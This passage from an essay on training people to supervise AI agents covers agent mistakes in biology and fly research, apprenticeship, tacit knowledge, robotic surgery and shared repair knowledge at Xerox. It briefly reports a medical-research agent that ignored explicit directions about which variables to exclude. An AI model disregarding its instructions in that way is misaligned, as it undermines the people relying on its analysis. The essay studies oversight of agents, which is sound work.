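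Jiang and colleagues then had agents practise by rewriting working functions whose contents had been removed, and compared the new versions' behaviour with the originals'. The agent revised its work after each comparison and wrote short notes on the lessons. The system later supplied these notes automatically when an agent worked on the relevant code. This method beat the best competing one by 16.7% in relative terms.

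So the conventions could be written down once an agent had broken them and seen the right answer, but reading alone had revealed very little. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge that nobody had thought to state. But the method needs a correct original for comparison, and an institution may not have one for a new kind of task.

### Asking an expert about one incident

Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interviews and observations meant to draw out the judgments behind expert performance. One well-known version is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989 after using it with fire commanders. The interviewer asks about a single real incident because general questions tend to get textbook answers. In later accounts of the method, the interviewer goes through the incident four times.

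*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a mistake that would make a suitable case. A computational biologist used an agent to test ideas on data from experiments that disrupt genes and measure what happens in the cells. In the third round, the agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it put every gene starting with CD in one family. But the CD label mostly reflects how biologists catalogued molecules on the surface of cells, and two genes that have it need not be related. The mistake compromised the round's conclusion and was uncovered when the biologist later audited the work with other AI agents.

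The table shows how an interview about this mistake might go. The biologist's answers are invented.

| Pass | What the interviewer does | What the biologist might say |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the incident | Asks for a case that turned on judgment, and listens without interrupting | Tells the story of the third round, from the question about paralogs to the audit |
| Build a timeline | Repeats the story, puts events in order and marks each point where someone could have acted differently | "I could have asked how it defined a paralog. Later, I could have looked at the families before accepting the conclusion." |
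| Go deeper | Asks what the expert saw, knew, expected and considered at each point | "The CD family was far too big. CD4 is an immune receptor and CD36 takes up fats." |
| Ask "what if?" | Changes the facts, and asks what a newcomer would have done | "A programmer might not have noticed. If it had only grouped the HOX genes, I might have missed it too, because those really are related." |

The interviewer could use these answers to write a rule that the agent must identify paralogs from a database of gene ancestry, never from their names. Supervisors could also learn to treat a gene family as suspect if it is too large or contains genes with unrelated functions. The most useful result may be the question the biologist wishes they had asked, which is how the agent defined the term, because a supervisor can ask that about any technical term in any field. In this case, they would still need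 to know some biology to judge the answer.

A fire commander has to reconstruct a fire from memory, but someone interviewing a supervisor of agents can open the trace at the moment when the agent chose its definition and ask what an expert would have noticed. These interviews should rely less on memory, though an expert who already knows the outcome may overestimate how obvious the fault was. They also take time and can only cover incidents that somebody has discovered.

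Recording experts at work is not an easy substitute. As *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out, many accounts of an expert's method will fit the same observed behaviour. If the biologist rejects an analysis, an observer can't tell whether the reason was the size of the family or one particular gene. The "what if" questions help separate such explanations because they cover cases the observer never saw.

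### Sorting the checks in fly research

In the fruit-fly analyses described earlier, a newcomer can learn more about some checks from a document than about others. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven stages of similar research and recorded how scientists usually check each one. They check some stages against a specification, some against examples that people have labelled, and others mainly by eye. The table combines several of those checks with the ones Ryo's laboratory needed.

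| What a newcomer mainly needs | Checks |
|---|---|
| A rule | Average within each fly before averaging across flies. Convert frame numbers between MATLAB and Python. Confirm that computed features match their equations. |
| Examples | Decide whether a fly is walking, whether a leg is on the ground, and whether software has found the right points on the body. |
| Knowledge of the field | Judge whether tracking has followed the right flies. Recognise an implausible gait. Decide when a good-looking number deserves a closer look. |

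The line between skill that can be written down and skill that can't is not sharp. The rule about averaging only helps someone who can tell which measurements came from the same fly. Another good rule, from a biologist at the Fred Hutch cancer centre in *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), is to write a very slow but obviously correct version of a calculation and use its output to test the agent's fast one. The supervisor then doesn't have to understand the fast version in full, but still needs to know enough to write a correct slow one.

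Horstmann and colleagues found that agents did well at computing features from equations and at classifying walking from labelled data. The agents failed all 12 attempts at tracking flies' bodies, where they had no labelled examples and had to judge their own output. They made images and inspected them, but across every task where they tried this, they misread the images, ignored them or inspected the wrong thing more often than they made an improvement. In one submitted solution, all of the real detections were visibly off the flies. Telling the agents to look at the images had little value if they couldn't see what was wrong in them.

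There were exceptions. Agents usually aligned the flies' paths to a common scale, a step that scientists check by eye. They passed only two of 12 attempts at labelling leg movements, even though they had examples. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, and a person may easily learn from an instruction what an agent does not.

Horstmann and colleagues could nevertheless score the tracking with a formula, because people had marked the flies' true positions in the video. Those labels turned a check by eye into a calculation, much as Cowan, David and Foray would expect. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, found something similar when agents reformatted data from mouse experiments. AI judges were unreliable at catching errors on their own, but they could automate much of the checking when given a reference solution, which a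 laboratory studying something new would lack.

The scientists also learned from writing the tasks down. Horstmann and colleagues had several reviewers go through each task, and they found assumptions that specialists had never thought to mention and bugs in the scientists' own code that peer review had missed.

### Writing for agents

Developers now codify their knowledge almost routinely. Park and colleagues first analysed a sample of Reddit threads, and 230 of the 1,114 passages they marked concerned updating assets, the files and tools that carry lessons from one task to the next. Only review came up more often. Some assets are instructions in ordinary language. Others are hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, for example to test the code after each edit. One developer preferred hooks because an agent may give less weight to written guidance as its working memory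 fills up, whereas a hook always runs. Another was tired of writing the same review comments and built a tool that checks for those problems automatically.

More ambitious projects resemble the expert systems of the 1980s. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a Chinese company's technical report, describes one such project, a platform that turns interviews and work records into collections of rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, unusual cases and skills. Here, a skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can load for a certain kind of work. Because agents can use ordinary language, the rules take much less work to program, but experts still have to notice what they know.

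It isn't clear how much these files help even the agents. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites one study in which instruction files cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they lowered success rates and raised costs by more than 20%. In a medical research example from *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, a detailed plan stopped an agent from selecting the wrong patients for an analysis, but other errors appeared, and the agent ignored explicit directions about which variables to leave out. A supervisor who has written a thorough file still needs to check whether the agent followed it.

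Experts may also be reluctant to contribute. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing. Each handled a simulated problem from their own line of work, such as a private complaint about a manager, then explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. An AI model turned their responses into a draft skill, which they could correct. They then decided whether to put it in a company repository. The researchers had randomly assigned some of them to share with other professionals and the rest with AI systems.

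Thirty of the 31 people in the first group agreed to share, compared with 23 of the 30 in the second. Those sharing with AI expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, and five of them mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. They said that credit and the right to correct or withdraw their contribution would make them more willing to share. The sample was small and nobody's job was at stake, so the difference may be larger or smaller in a real workplace.

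The most common worry in both groups was that their knowledge would lose its context. Seven people in the AI group and nine in the other raised it unprompted. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall made a similar objection. Most participants changed little in the drafts, which might mean that the AI model had captured what they knew. But people who can't easily say what they know may also fail to notice what a summary has left out. Song and colleagues studied the decision to share and did not test whether anyone, human or AI, worked better with the result.

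### Do the files teach people?

Expert systems also show how much written rules can leave out. After MYCIN had proved successful, William Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from its rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he explained why the rules made poor teaching material. One of them ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. That was enough for the program, but a student would also want to know that the drug binds to growing teeth and permanently discolours them. Someone who knows this will find the rule easier to remember, and can see that stained teeth may be acceptable when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. Clancey had to add the reasons and the diagnostic strategy that the experts had left out.

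Agents' files can have the same gap. "Never identify paralogs from their names" is enough to prevent one mistake, but a new supervisor who reads it won't learn what made the mistake visible or where a similar one might occur. Hooks make this worse because they run in the background, and a newcomer may never find out what they prevent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble partly because coworkers had set up the agents: "I didn't set up the exact agents that we use to assign tasks."

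Some organisations write for both agents and people. Bakal describes 87 skills at Yahoo that are meant to help agents, newly hired engineers and engineers working on unfamiliar code. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. But an agent mostly applies the knowledge for them, so the time saved doesn't show that they have become better at judging the agent's work. It might even mean that they get less practice.

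The person who writes the file may learn more than anyone who reads it. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) mentions an engineer who had to explain his goals to an AI system and ended up stating design decisions he had left implicit. This is one anecdote from social media, but it fits what happened when the fly researchers wrote down their tasks. A team could therefore have newcomers draft the lessons from an incident and experts correct the drafts, instead of having the experts or the agent write them.

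Park and colleagues also found that some developers keep documents for themselves, such as a description of what a feature should do or notes on where they stopped work. These mostly help people keep track of a project. A document meant to teach supervision would need to describe how the fault happened, show the part of the trace where a person could have noticed it, and explain why it mattered. The critical decision method produces all of this, but an agent's instruction file usually needs only the final rule.

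No one seems to have directly tested whether reading a team's skill files helps a new supervisor catch an agent's mistakes. The chick-sexing experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show newcomers a set of traces, some with faults, then give a third of the newcomers the agent's file, a third the fuller account written for people, and the rest nothing. They would then test everyone on new traces, which should include some faults that neither document mentions.

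## What does an apprentice learn beside an expert?

A newcomer may be unable to do the work even with a full written account of it. Harry Collins spent years studying physicists who tried to reproduce each other's results. They knew the field and had the published papers, but many succeeded only after spending time with someone who had already produced the result.

### What the papers left out

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Other groups had reached only about half that pressure, because the current tended to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

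In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill reached Britain. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built it from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned by visiting or phoning a laboratory that had succeeded, or when someone moved from one laboratory to another.

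Secrecy explains part of this, because the laboratories were competing. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". These scientists could have written down what they withheld. But visits to open laboratories often failed too, because the hosts didn't know which features of their own laser mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory said he was able to notice this only because of his previous experience.

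*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a harder case, measuring the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away, and physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

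The experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread, pump out the air, set the crystal vibrating and time how slowly the vibration dies away, which gives its Q. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is, so the skill lies in preventing leaks. In 1998, a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, but he then told them it was poorer than he had thought. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

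Collins identified five kinds of knowledge that can pass between people in this way. The last column of the table gives a possible example of each in supervising an AI agent.

| Kind of knowledge | In the sapphire work | For a supervisor of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps a trick back, or a journal has no room for it | Checkhov halved the pumping time by using a poorer vacuum for trial runs | Which parts of a trace the expert skips |
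| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention it and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | He hung the crystal on a very short thread | Counting the records before and after the agent combines two files |
| Ostensive: someone has to point to it | How much grease to leave on the thread | What an odd plot looks like |
| Unrecognised: the expert does it without realising that it matters | Parts of how he chose and greased the thread | Opening the output file before reading the agent's summary of it |
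| Uncognizable: people can do it but don't know how, as when they speak their own language | Probably nothing, because both groups shared the same scientific background | Sensing that an explanation sounds wrong for the field |

The Moscow team had already published some of this. Their book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, mattered where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take that for a rough sketch. The Glasgow group had to watch Checkhov to learn which details to take literally.

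The head of the group said that "the thing that we learned most of all was patience". Before the visits, the group might have accepted a reading after getting it several times in one morning. Checkhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed a result. A manual can tell people to be patient, but as Collins points out, there is no exact language for how much care to take. He suggests that scientists at least report how hard a measurement was, for example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A team that supervises agents could likewise record in its task notes how long a proper review took and how often the first impression was wrong.

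The visits weren't strictly necessary for repeating the Russian result, since an Australian group briefly reported doing so independently in July 1999. But within a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group became convinced that the Russian measurements were sound. Its members stayed convinced through months of failure, which gave them a reason to keep going.

Mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the Q too low, so the Glasgow group could see that it was missing something and ask for help. A newcomer who has reviewed an agent's work badly, however, will often see a finished file and passing tests, and so have no reason to ask for help.

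### When the practice stops

If a skill passes only from person to person, it can disappear when people stop practising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this could happen even to knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed judgment to know which results to trust.

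MacKenzie's account of these interviews in *Knowing Machines* includes estimates that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". Younger designers instead reviewed their simulation output with older colleagues who had seen real tests. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if design and testing stopped for a couple of generations, the documents would survive but later designers would have to recreate the judgment.

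This is a forecast, and the evidence for it is indirect. Soviet and British teams both tried to copy an early American design, the Soviets from a detailed description and the British with people who had worked on the original. Both took longer than the Americans had, though they also had to build up the industry to produce the materials. The designers' testimony is also open to question, because MacKenzie acknowledges that some of it was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban that would have threatened their work.

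Still, those younger designers had a job much like supervising an agent, because they had to judge whether to believe a machine's output. They learned to do this from people who had seen the machine's predictions fail. An institution that lets such people leave before anyone has worked with them may lose the ability to tell when the output is wrong, even if it keeps its files and programs.

### How a beginner gets into the work

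The Glasgow physicists were already skilled when they met Checkhov, but a beginner first needs something useful to do. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger called the usual arrangement legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers take a small part in real work from the start, with an accepted place among the people who do it, and gradually take on more. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* explains that newcomers absorb a community's ways of acting as they become members of it.

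One of their cases is the training of tailors in Liberia, which Lave had studied. Beginners sew on buttons, according to a downes.ca review of her later work. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a 1991 article published by the American Federation of Teachers, describes what comes next. Apprentices learn to put a garment together from pieces that someone else has cut, and only later to cut the pieces themselves. They start with drawers, which have straight lines and few parts, and move on to blouses, which have curves, pockets and a collar. By the time they cut cloth, they know what each piece is for. A crooked button is also much easier to replace than a badly cut piece.

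The same order might suit people who supervise agents. A newcomer could begin by checking finished work, then learn to read traces, and finally write the agent's tasks and limits. They would learn from reviewing what vague instructions lead to before writing their own.

Someone sitting beside an expert who is reading a trace mostly sees scrolling, whereas a tailor's apprentice can see the needle move. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, by Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman (1986), deals with a similar problem in schools, where neither the teacher nor the pupil can see how the other is thinking. It adapts apprenticeship so that both make their thinking visible, using six methods.

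In modelling, the expert does the task while explaining their thoughts aloud. In coaching, the expert watches the learner do it and offers hints and feedback. In scaffolding, the expert gives the learner support, such as a prompt card, or does the parts the learner can't yet manage. In fading, the expert gradually withdraws this support.

Articulation means getting learners to put their reasoning into words. In reflection, they compare how they did the task with how an expert or another learner did it. It helps to go back over only the decisive moments, which Collins and colleagues call an abstracted replay. In exploration, learners work on their own and choose some of the problems themselves.

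The best-known results come from reading lessons in which pupils took turns at being the teacher, asking questions about a paragraph and summarising it. In a pilot study described by AFT, weak readers went from 15% to 85% on comprehension tests after about 20 sessions. Six months later they still scored 60%, and one more session brought them back to 85%. The gains are very large, but the lessons used several of the methods at once, so the scores don't show which of them helped. Understanding a paragraph is also very different from finding a fault in an agent's trace. Pupils had to judge other people's questions and summaries as well as produce their own, and this is the part most likely to carry over, because supervising is mostly judging someone else's work.

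### When the expert no longer needs help

Traditional apprenticeship works partly because the master needs another pair of hands. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes how a resident, or surgeon in training, gets less practice when the senior surgeon doesn't need her help. In a traditional open operation, they both have their hands in the patient, and she leads while he guides her. Six months later, she assists at a robotic operation, where he controls all the instruments from a console and can do the whole procedure himself. He knows that she needs practice, but she would be slower and make more mistakes, so she will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. If she slips, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

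Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) draws on two years of fieldwork at five sites and on interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. Residents learned open surgery well by the approved method of gradually doing more, but that method mostly failed in robotic surgery. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) also notes that the robot separates the trainer from the trainee and makes the surgeon less dependent on assistance.

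A minority of residents became competent anyway. Some specialised in robotic surgery very early, often in medical school, and got less general training as a result. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) describes some who practised on simulators and watched videos of operations in every spare minute. Others found ways to operate with little supervision on procedures they could only just manage. Residents in urology, the specialty with the most robotic experience, for example, rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well. Those surgeons were more willing to let the residents operate and less able to notice when they did it badly.

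Beane called this shadow learning because it broke the norms of medical training and happened mostly out of sight. It produced some good robotic surgeons, but also narrow specialists and too few experts to meet demand. The unsupervised practice took place on real patients. *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* (Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues, April 2026) reported that surgeons still hadn't agreed on a standard training pathway for residents.

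An agent can remove the need for a junior in much the same way. A senior analyst who once gave a junior data to clean can now give it to an agent, and will probably get it back sooner. Beane reports a similar change at an investment bank that the researcher Callen Anthony studied. Junior analysts pulled reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them alone. This saved the partners time, but the juniors no longer learned how to value a company.

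One group at the bank ignored the new practice and kept doing the analysis together. This was slower, and the juniors made some mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that different software packages could give valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars, which the bank might never have found out if they had only passed the reports along.

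Supervising agents is easier to practise than surgery in one respect, because a junior can redo the senior's work. A hospital can't let a resident repeat an operation on the same patient to compare the result with the surgeon's, but a team can easily copy an agent's trace and output. The junior can then review in full the same run the senior has just judged, without delaying the work or putting anything at risk, even if the senior doesn't need help. The team has to set up this practice deliberately, though, because the work will get done without it.

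### Ten weeks of reviewing the same runs

In this invented example, Ines works for a supermarket chain, where an AI agent writes reports on which suppliers deliver late. She has supervised the agent for two years, and Tom has just joined her team.

In the first week, Ines demonstrates a review by opening a run that neither of them has seen and thinking aloud as she reads. Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics teacher described by AFT, did something similar by solving difficult problems his students brought to class. A teacher who prepares the example in advance tends to leave out the false starts.

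Ines skips the first 40 steps, where the agent lists files and installs software. She stops where it combines the list of deliveries with their arrival times, because in her experience that is where records go missing. The list shrank from 12,480 deliveries to 11,902 at this step because the agent dropped 578 that had no arrival time. It then counted 714 late deliveries and reported a late rate of 6.0%. But a delivery may have no arrival time because it never arrived. If all 578 were late, the true rate is 10.4%, and if none were, it is 5.7%. Ines sends the report back. Tom has also watched her spend ten minutes on a warning about date formats that turned out to be harmless.

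From the second week, Tom and Ines review the same five runs separately. Before they talk, Tom writes down whether he would accept each report, which step worried him most and how sure he is. This is called articulation. If he heard Ines's answer first, he might feel that he would have thought of it himself, and neither of them would find out what he misses.

Then they compare notes, which is reflection. Tom accepted one report with 80% confidence because all the totals added up. Ines rejected it because a supplier that changed its name in March is missing from the second half of the year. She had checked whether anything was missing from the table, while Tom had checked only the figures in it. After a few weeks, Ines can see from the notes that Tom often makes this kind of mistake, so she knows what to work on with him.

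She coaches him by watching him review a run. When he gets stuck, she asks how many suppliers there should be and lets him work out why it matters. For scaffolding, she first gives him a card of three questions and only the 30 steps around the point where the agent combines its files. In the fourth week she gives him the whole trace, and in the fifth she takes away the card. By the eighth week he is exploring. He chooses which runs to examine closely and writes a task for the agent himself. He finds that he can check the report in half the time if he tells the agent to list every record it leaves out.

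Tom's authority also grows in stages.

| Weeks | What Tom may decide | What Ines still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing, but he records his verdicts from week 2 | Makes every decision |
| 3–5 | He may send a report back to the agent | Reviews every report that he would accept |
| 6–8 | He may release internal reports that are easy to correct | Rechecks a random sample of them |
| 9 onwards | He may set routine tasks and release most reports | Rechecks a smaller sample, and reviews any report that could cost a supplier its contract |

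Tom can reject reports before he can accept them because wrongly rejecting one only wastes some time, whereas wrongly accepting one may mislead the buyers. The random sample is meant to catch bad reports he accepts. The weeks are only a guide, and Ines should hold him back if his verdicts aren't yet reliable.

Ordinary work will not supply enough faults for this. If 3% of runs contain one, as in the earlier invented example, Tom would see only one or two in 50 runs. Ines would need to keep old runs with known faults and mix them with sound ones without telling him which are which. She should also not treat her own verdict as the answer, because Tom will sometimes be right when they disagree. They can check the delivery records to find out.

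### Slow, uneven and short of experts

This takes up an expert's time. If Ines spends 90 minutes a week comparing notes, that adds up to 15 hours over ten weeks, plus the time she spends on modelling and coaching. That is far less than the ten years it may take to train a weapons designer, but Tom wouldn't be an expert at the end of it. He would have seen one agent do one kind of report, and nobody knows how long it takes to become good at supervising agents in general.

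What an apprentice learns also depends on who the expert is. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which every novice ends up exactly as skilled as their mentor. That is a simplification, since real learners can overtake their teachers, but giving every newcomer a mentor still doesn't give them all the same training. Some experts explain badly, and others may withhold what makes them valuable, as some of the laser builders did. Traditional apprentices often had access to several masters, which AFT says helped them see that there is more than one way to do a task. For the same reason, Tom could compare his verdicts with a second reviewer's every few weeks.

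Experts pass on bad habits along with good ones. One version of the TEA laser needed electrodes with a particular curve. The laboratory that supplied the design gave others the equations for the curve and also gave them the impression that they had to machine the metal very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another had filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

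Ines might also redo all the agent's arithmetic by hand because a model she used two years ago was bad at it. Tom would copy her, and might never learn that the check had stopped being useful. The team can test the check on the saved runs. If it doesn't expose any of their known faults, and nobody can remember when it last caught an error, the team could probably do it less often and use the time for something else.

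A harder problem is that apprenticeship needs experts, and people have only been supervising AI agents for a few years. The laser builders were in a similar position. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his device worked, yet other laboratories learned to build it from people like him. So a teacher doesn't have to understand a skill fully to pass it on. But everyone could see whether a laser worked, so they knew which builders to learn from. In supervising agents, someone who has spent two years accepting faulty reports may look as experienced as someone who has spent two years catching the faults.

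Some of the expertise is much older than the agents, though. Ryo knew how flies walk and how to average measurements from them before any agent tried to. Where nobody is expert in both the subject and the agent, an institution could pair someone who knows the subject with someone who has read a lot of agent traces. Each would commit to a verdict before hearing the other's. Since neither could claim to be the master, they would have to settle disagreements by going back to the data.

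## What do groups of practitioners pass on?

An apprentice can only learn from an expert about faults that the expert has come across. In the earlier invented example, someone supervising a very reliable agent learned of each kind of fault once every two years. If ten such supervisors told each other about every fault they learned of, each would hear of every kind about five times a year. But hearing about a fault may teach much less than finding one, and how people tell each other about their work probably matters. Researchers have studied how people do this in much older trades.

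The idea of a community of practice comes from Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's work on how newcomers join a trade. *Communities of practice and social learning systems* (Wenger, 1999) defines such a community by three features. Its members have worked out together what their work is about and hold each other to it (joint enterprise). They deal with each other often enough to build norms and trust (mutual engagement). They also share words, routines, tools and stories (shared repertoire). Ten people who supervise agents in the same building but never discuss it are not a community of practice, because they have none of these features.

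Wenger describes a company that sets its staff a target of 33 medical claims a day. The target doesn't cover what it takes to do this well, and the claims processors work that out among themselves. An employer could similarly require a person to review every agent run, and the reviewers would decide among themselves whether reading the agent's summary counts as a review. A newcomer will probably adopt the group's standard.

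### Copiers with misleading error codes

In the best-known study of such a group, done in the 1980s, the anthropologist Julian Orr took Xerox's three-week repair course and then followed the technicians who repaired its photocopiers. Technicians were supposed to read the machine's error code, look it up in the manual and follow the steps. But as Brown and Duguid explain in *Balancing Act* (2000), large copiers differed in their age, use and surroundings, and technicians constantly met problems that the manual didn't cover.

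Orr watched a technician struggle with a new copier that had never worked properly. It showed a different error message each time it failed, and replacing or adjusting the parts each message pointed to didn't help. The technician called in a specialist, who was baffled too. They could have replaced the machine, but both saw this as a last resort because the company would lose money and the customer's faith in its technicians, according to an account by Brown and Duguid that Doty (2003) quotes in *Transforming Capabilities*.

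So they ran the copier repeatedly and recorded its state each time it crashed. Meanwhile, they told each other stories about machines that had behaved similarly. The stories helped them keep track of what this machine had done and of their theories about it. After some hours, they found a single explanation that fitted both the crashes and the cases they remembered, and they worked out how to fix the copier. Other technicians in the group then passed the solution around.

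Technicians told "war stories" over breakfast, lunch and games of cribbage. Brand, in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, quotes one about a copier with an upgraded circuit board. A short circuit in a dicorotron, a part that helps control the electric fields used in copying, used to burn out the old board. The new board survived, but the machine crashed and showed the code E053. The manual's advice for E053 was to replace other parts, so a technician could spend hours on them while the machine kept crashing. Occasionally a second code, F066, also appeared, and the advice for that code pointed straight to the dicorotrons. The storyteller and a colleague had needed four hours to find this out.

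Anyone who remembered the story could save those four hours. It also explained what had misled the two technicians, which might help a listener with a slightly different fault. The manual gave steps without reasons, like the MYCIN rules that William Clancey found hard to teach from. Orr also noticed that technicians kept their stories very short, then went back and added detail if a listener looked confused, which a document can't do.

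Brown and Duguid argued in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991) that people's work usually differs fundamentally from how manuals and training programmes describe it. They concluded from Orr's fieldwork that the technicians' most critical resource was each other, and that the group held more knowledge than any one member or the company's documents. They wrote that a quick breakfast could be worth hours of training.

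Nobody measured that. Orr observed about a dozen technicians closely, but he didn't compare them with others who kept to themselves. The technicians he observed had also spent years on an especially unreliable earlier copier and had learned from it to pool what they knew. Two people have an obvious reason to compare stories when a copier crashes, but often not when an agent makes a mistake, so a team of supervisors would have to set aside time to talk about work that looks fine.

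### Eureka

A story told at breakfast reached a dozen of Xerox's roughly 25,000 technicians. The company's researchers first tried to help them with an expert system. Technicians who saw it in 1991 called it ingenious but not much use, since it covered only common faults they could already fix. Whalen and Bobrow explain in *Communal knowledge sharing* (2011) that the technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of the technicians' own tips.

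Each tip set out a problem, its cause and a solution. The technician who proposed the tip improved it with a local expert. Other technicians and engineers then reviewed it, removed duplicates and called in specialists to settle doubts. Xerox offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system worried that payment would lead people to put quantity over quality. They asked to have their names on the tips instead. At one meeting in Canada, colleagues gave a contributor a standing ovation.

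A trial in France provides unusually good evidence for a system of this kind. Brand reports that the designers trained 40 technicians to use Eureka and compared them with 40 similar technicians who didn't have it. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times, with no significant difference on the other measures. The evidence would be stronger if the technicians had been assigned at random instead of matched, and the designers were testing their own system. Still, Xerox France gave Eureka to all 1,300 of its technicians, and a fifth of them contributed tips within a year.

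The figures for the whole company are rougher. Brown and Duguid, who both had ties to Xerox, estimated total savings of $100 million. Workforce's *Building Business Values Through Online Knowledge* put the savings at $15 to $20 million a year. At that rate, it would take at least five years to save $100 million.

Even the favourite success story about Eureka changed as people retold it. Staff in Brazil were about to replace a $40,000 copier when they found a tip from Canada. According to Brown and Duguid, the tip led them to replace a 50-cent fuse, but in KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, the part is a 90-cent connector. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) examines how the story of the technicians also changed between Orr's study and a later management case study. Supervisors of agents can guard against this by keeping the relevant part of the trace with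 each story.

In the French trial, tips helped people repair copiers faster and more cheaply, but the trial doesn't show that they became better at diagnosis. One technician said that reading about other people's workarounds had helped him develop his own skills. The database lost most of what local teams knew about dealing with customers, perhaps because each team's customers were different. A shared collection of agent faults might likewise work well for faults that everyone meets, but poorly for passing on what one department considers good enough.

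### How doctors review what went wrong

Hospitals trade cases more formally, in morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors meet regularly to discuss patients who died or had complications. Someone who treated the patient, often a junior doctor, tells the story in order. Colleagues ask about the decisions, and the group tries to agree on what to do differently next time.

Doctors in these meetings don't always discuss the mistake. Pierluissi and colleagues (2003) studied 332 case presentations at four American teaching hospitals in *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*. In surgery, 42% of the cases involved an error that had harmed the patient, compared with 18% in internal medicine. Surgeons discussed these errors as errors about three-quarters of the time, and internal medicine doctors only about half the time. The meeting leaders seldom admitted to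 an error of their own. A junior doctor could attend many such meetings and learn mainly how to avoid discussing a mistake.

There is little good evidence that the conferences make patients safer, partly because it is hard to find comparable hospitals that don't hold them. Reviewing work in general does seem to help. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, compared with control groups. But people in a debrief usually discuss something they have just done, whereas most supervisors on a team would be hearing about someone else's run.

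In a small experiment for *Using "War Stories" to Train for Adaptive Performance* (2006), Joung, Hesketh and Neal gave 59 firefighters case studies of past incidents. One group read about commanders who made errors with severe consequences, while the other read about the same incidents handled well. The results gave some support to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. This is a reason for a team to collect its bad runs and describe the mistakes as well as the correct method.

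People also have to be willing to report their mistakes. American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Eureka's technicians wanted their names on their solutions, but a supervisor who has let a bad report through may not want to be named. A team could credit whoever writes up a case and leave out the name of whoever missed the fault.

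### Published incidents as teaching cases

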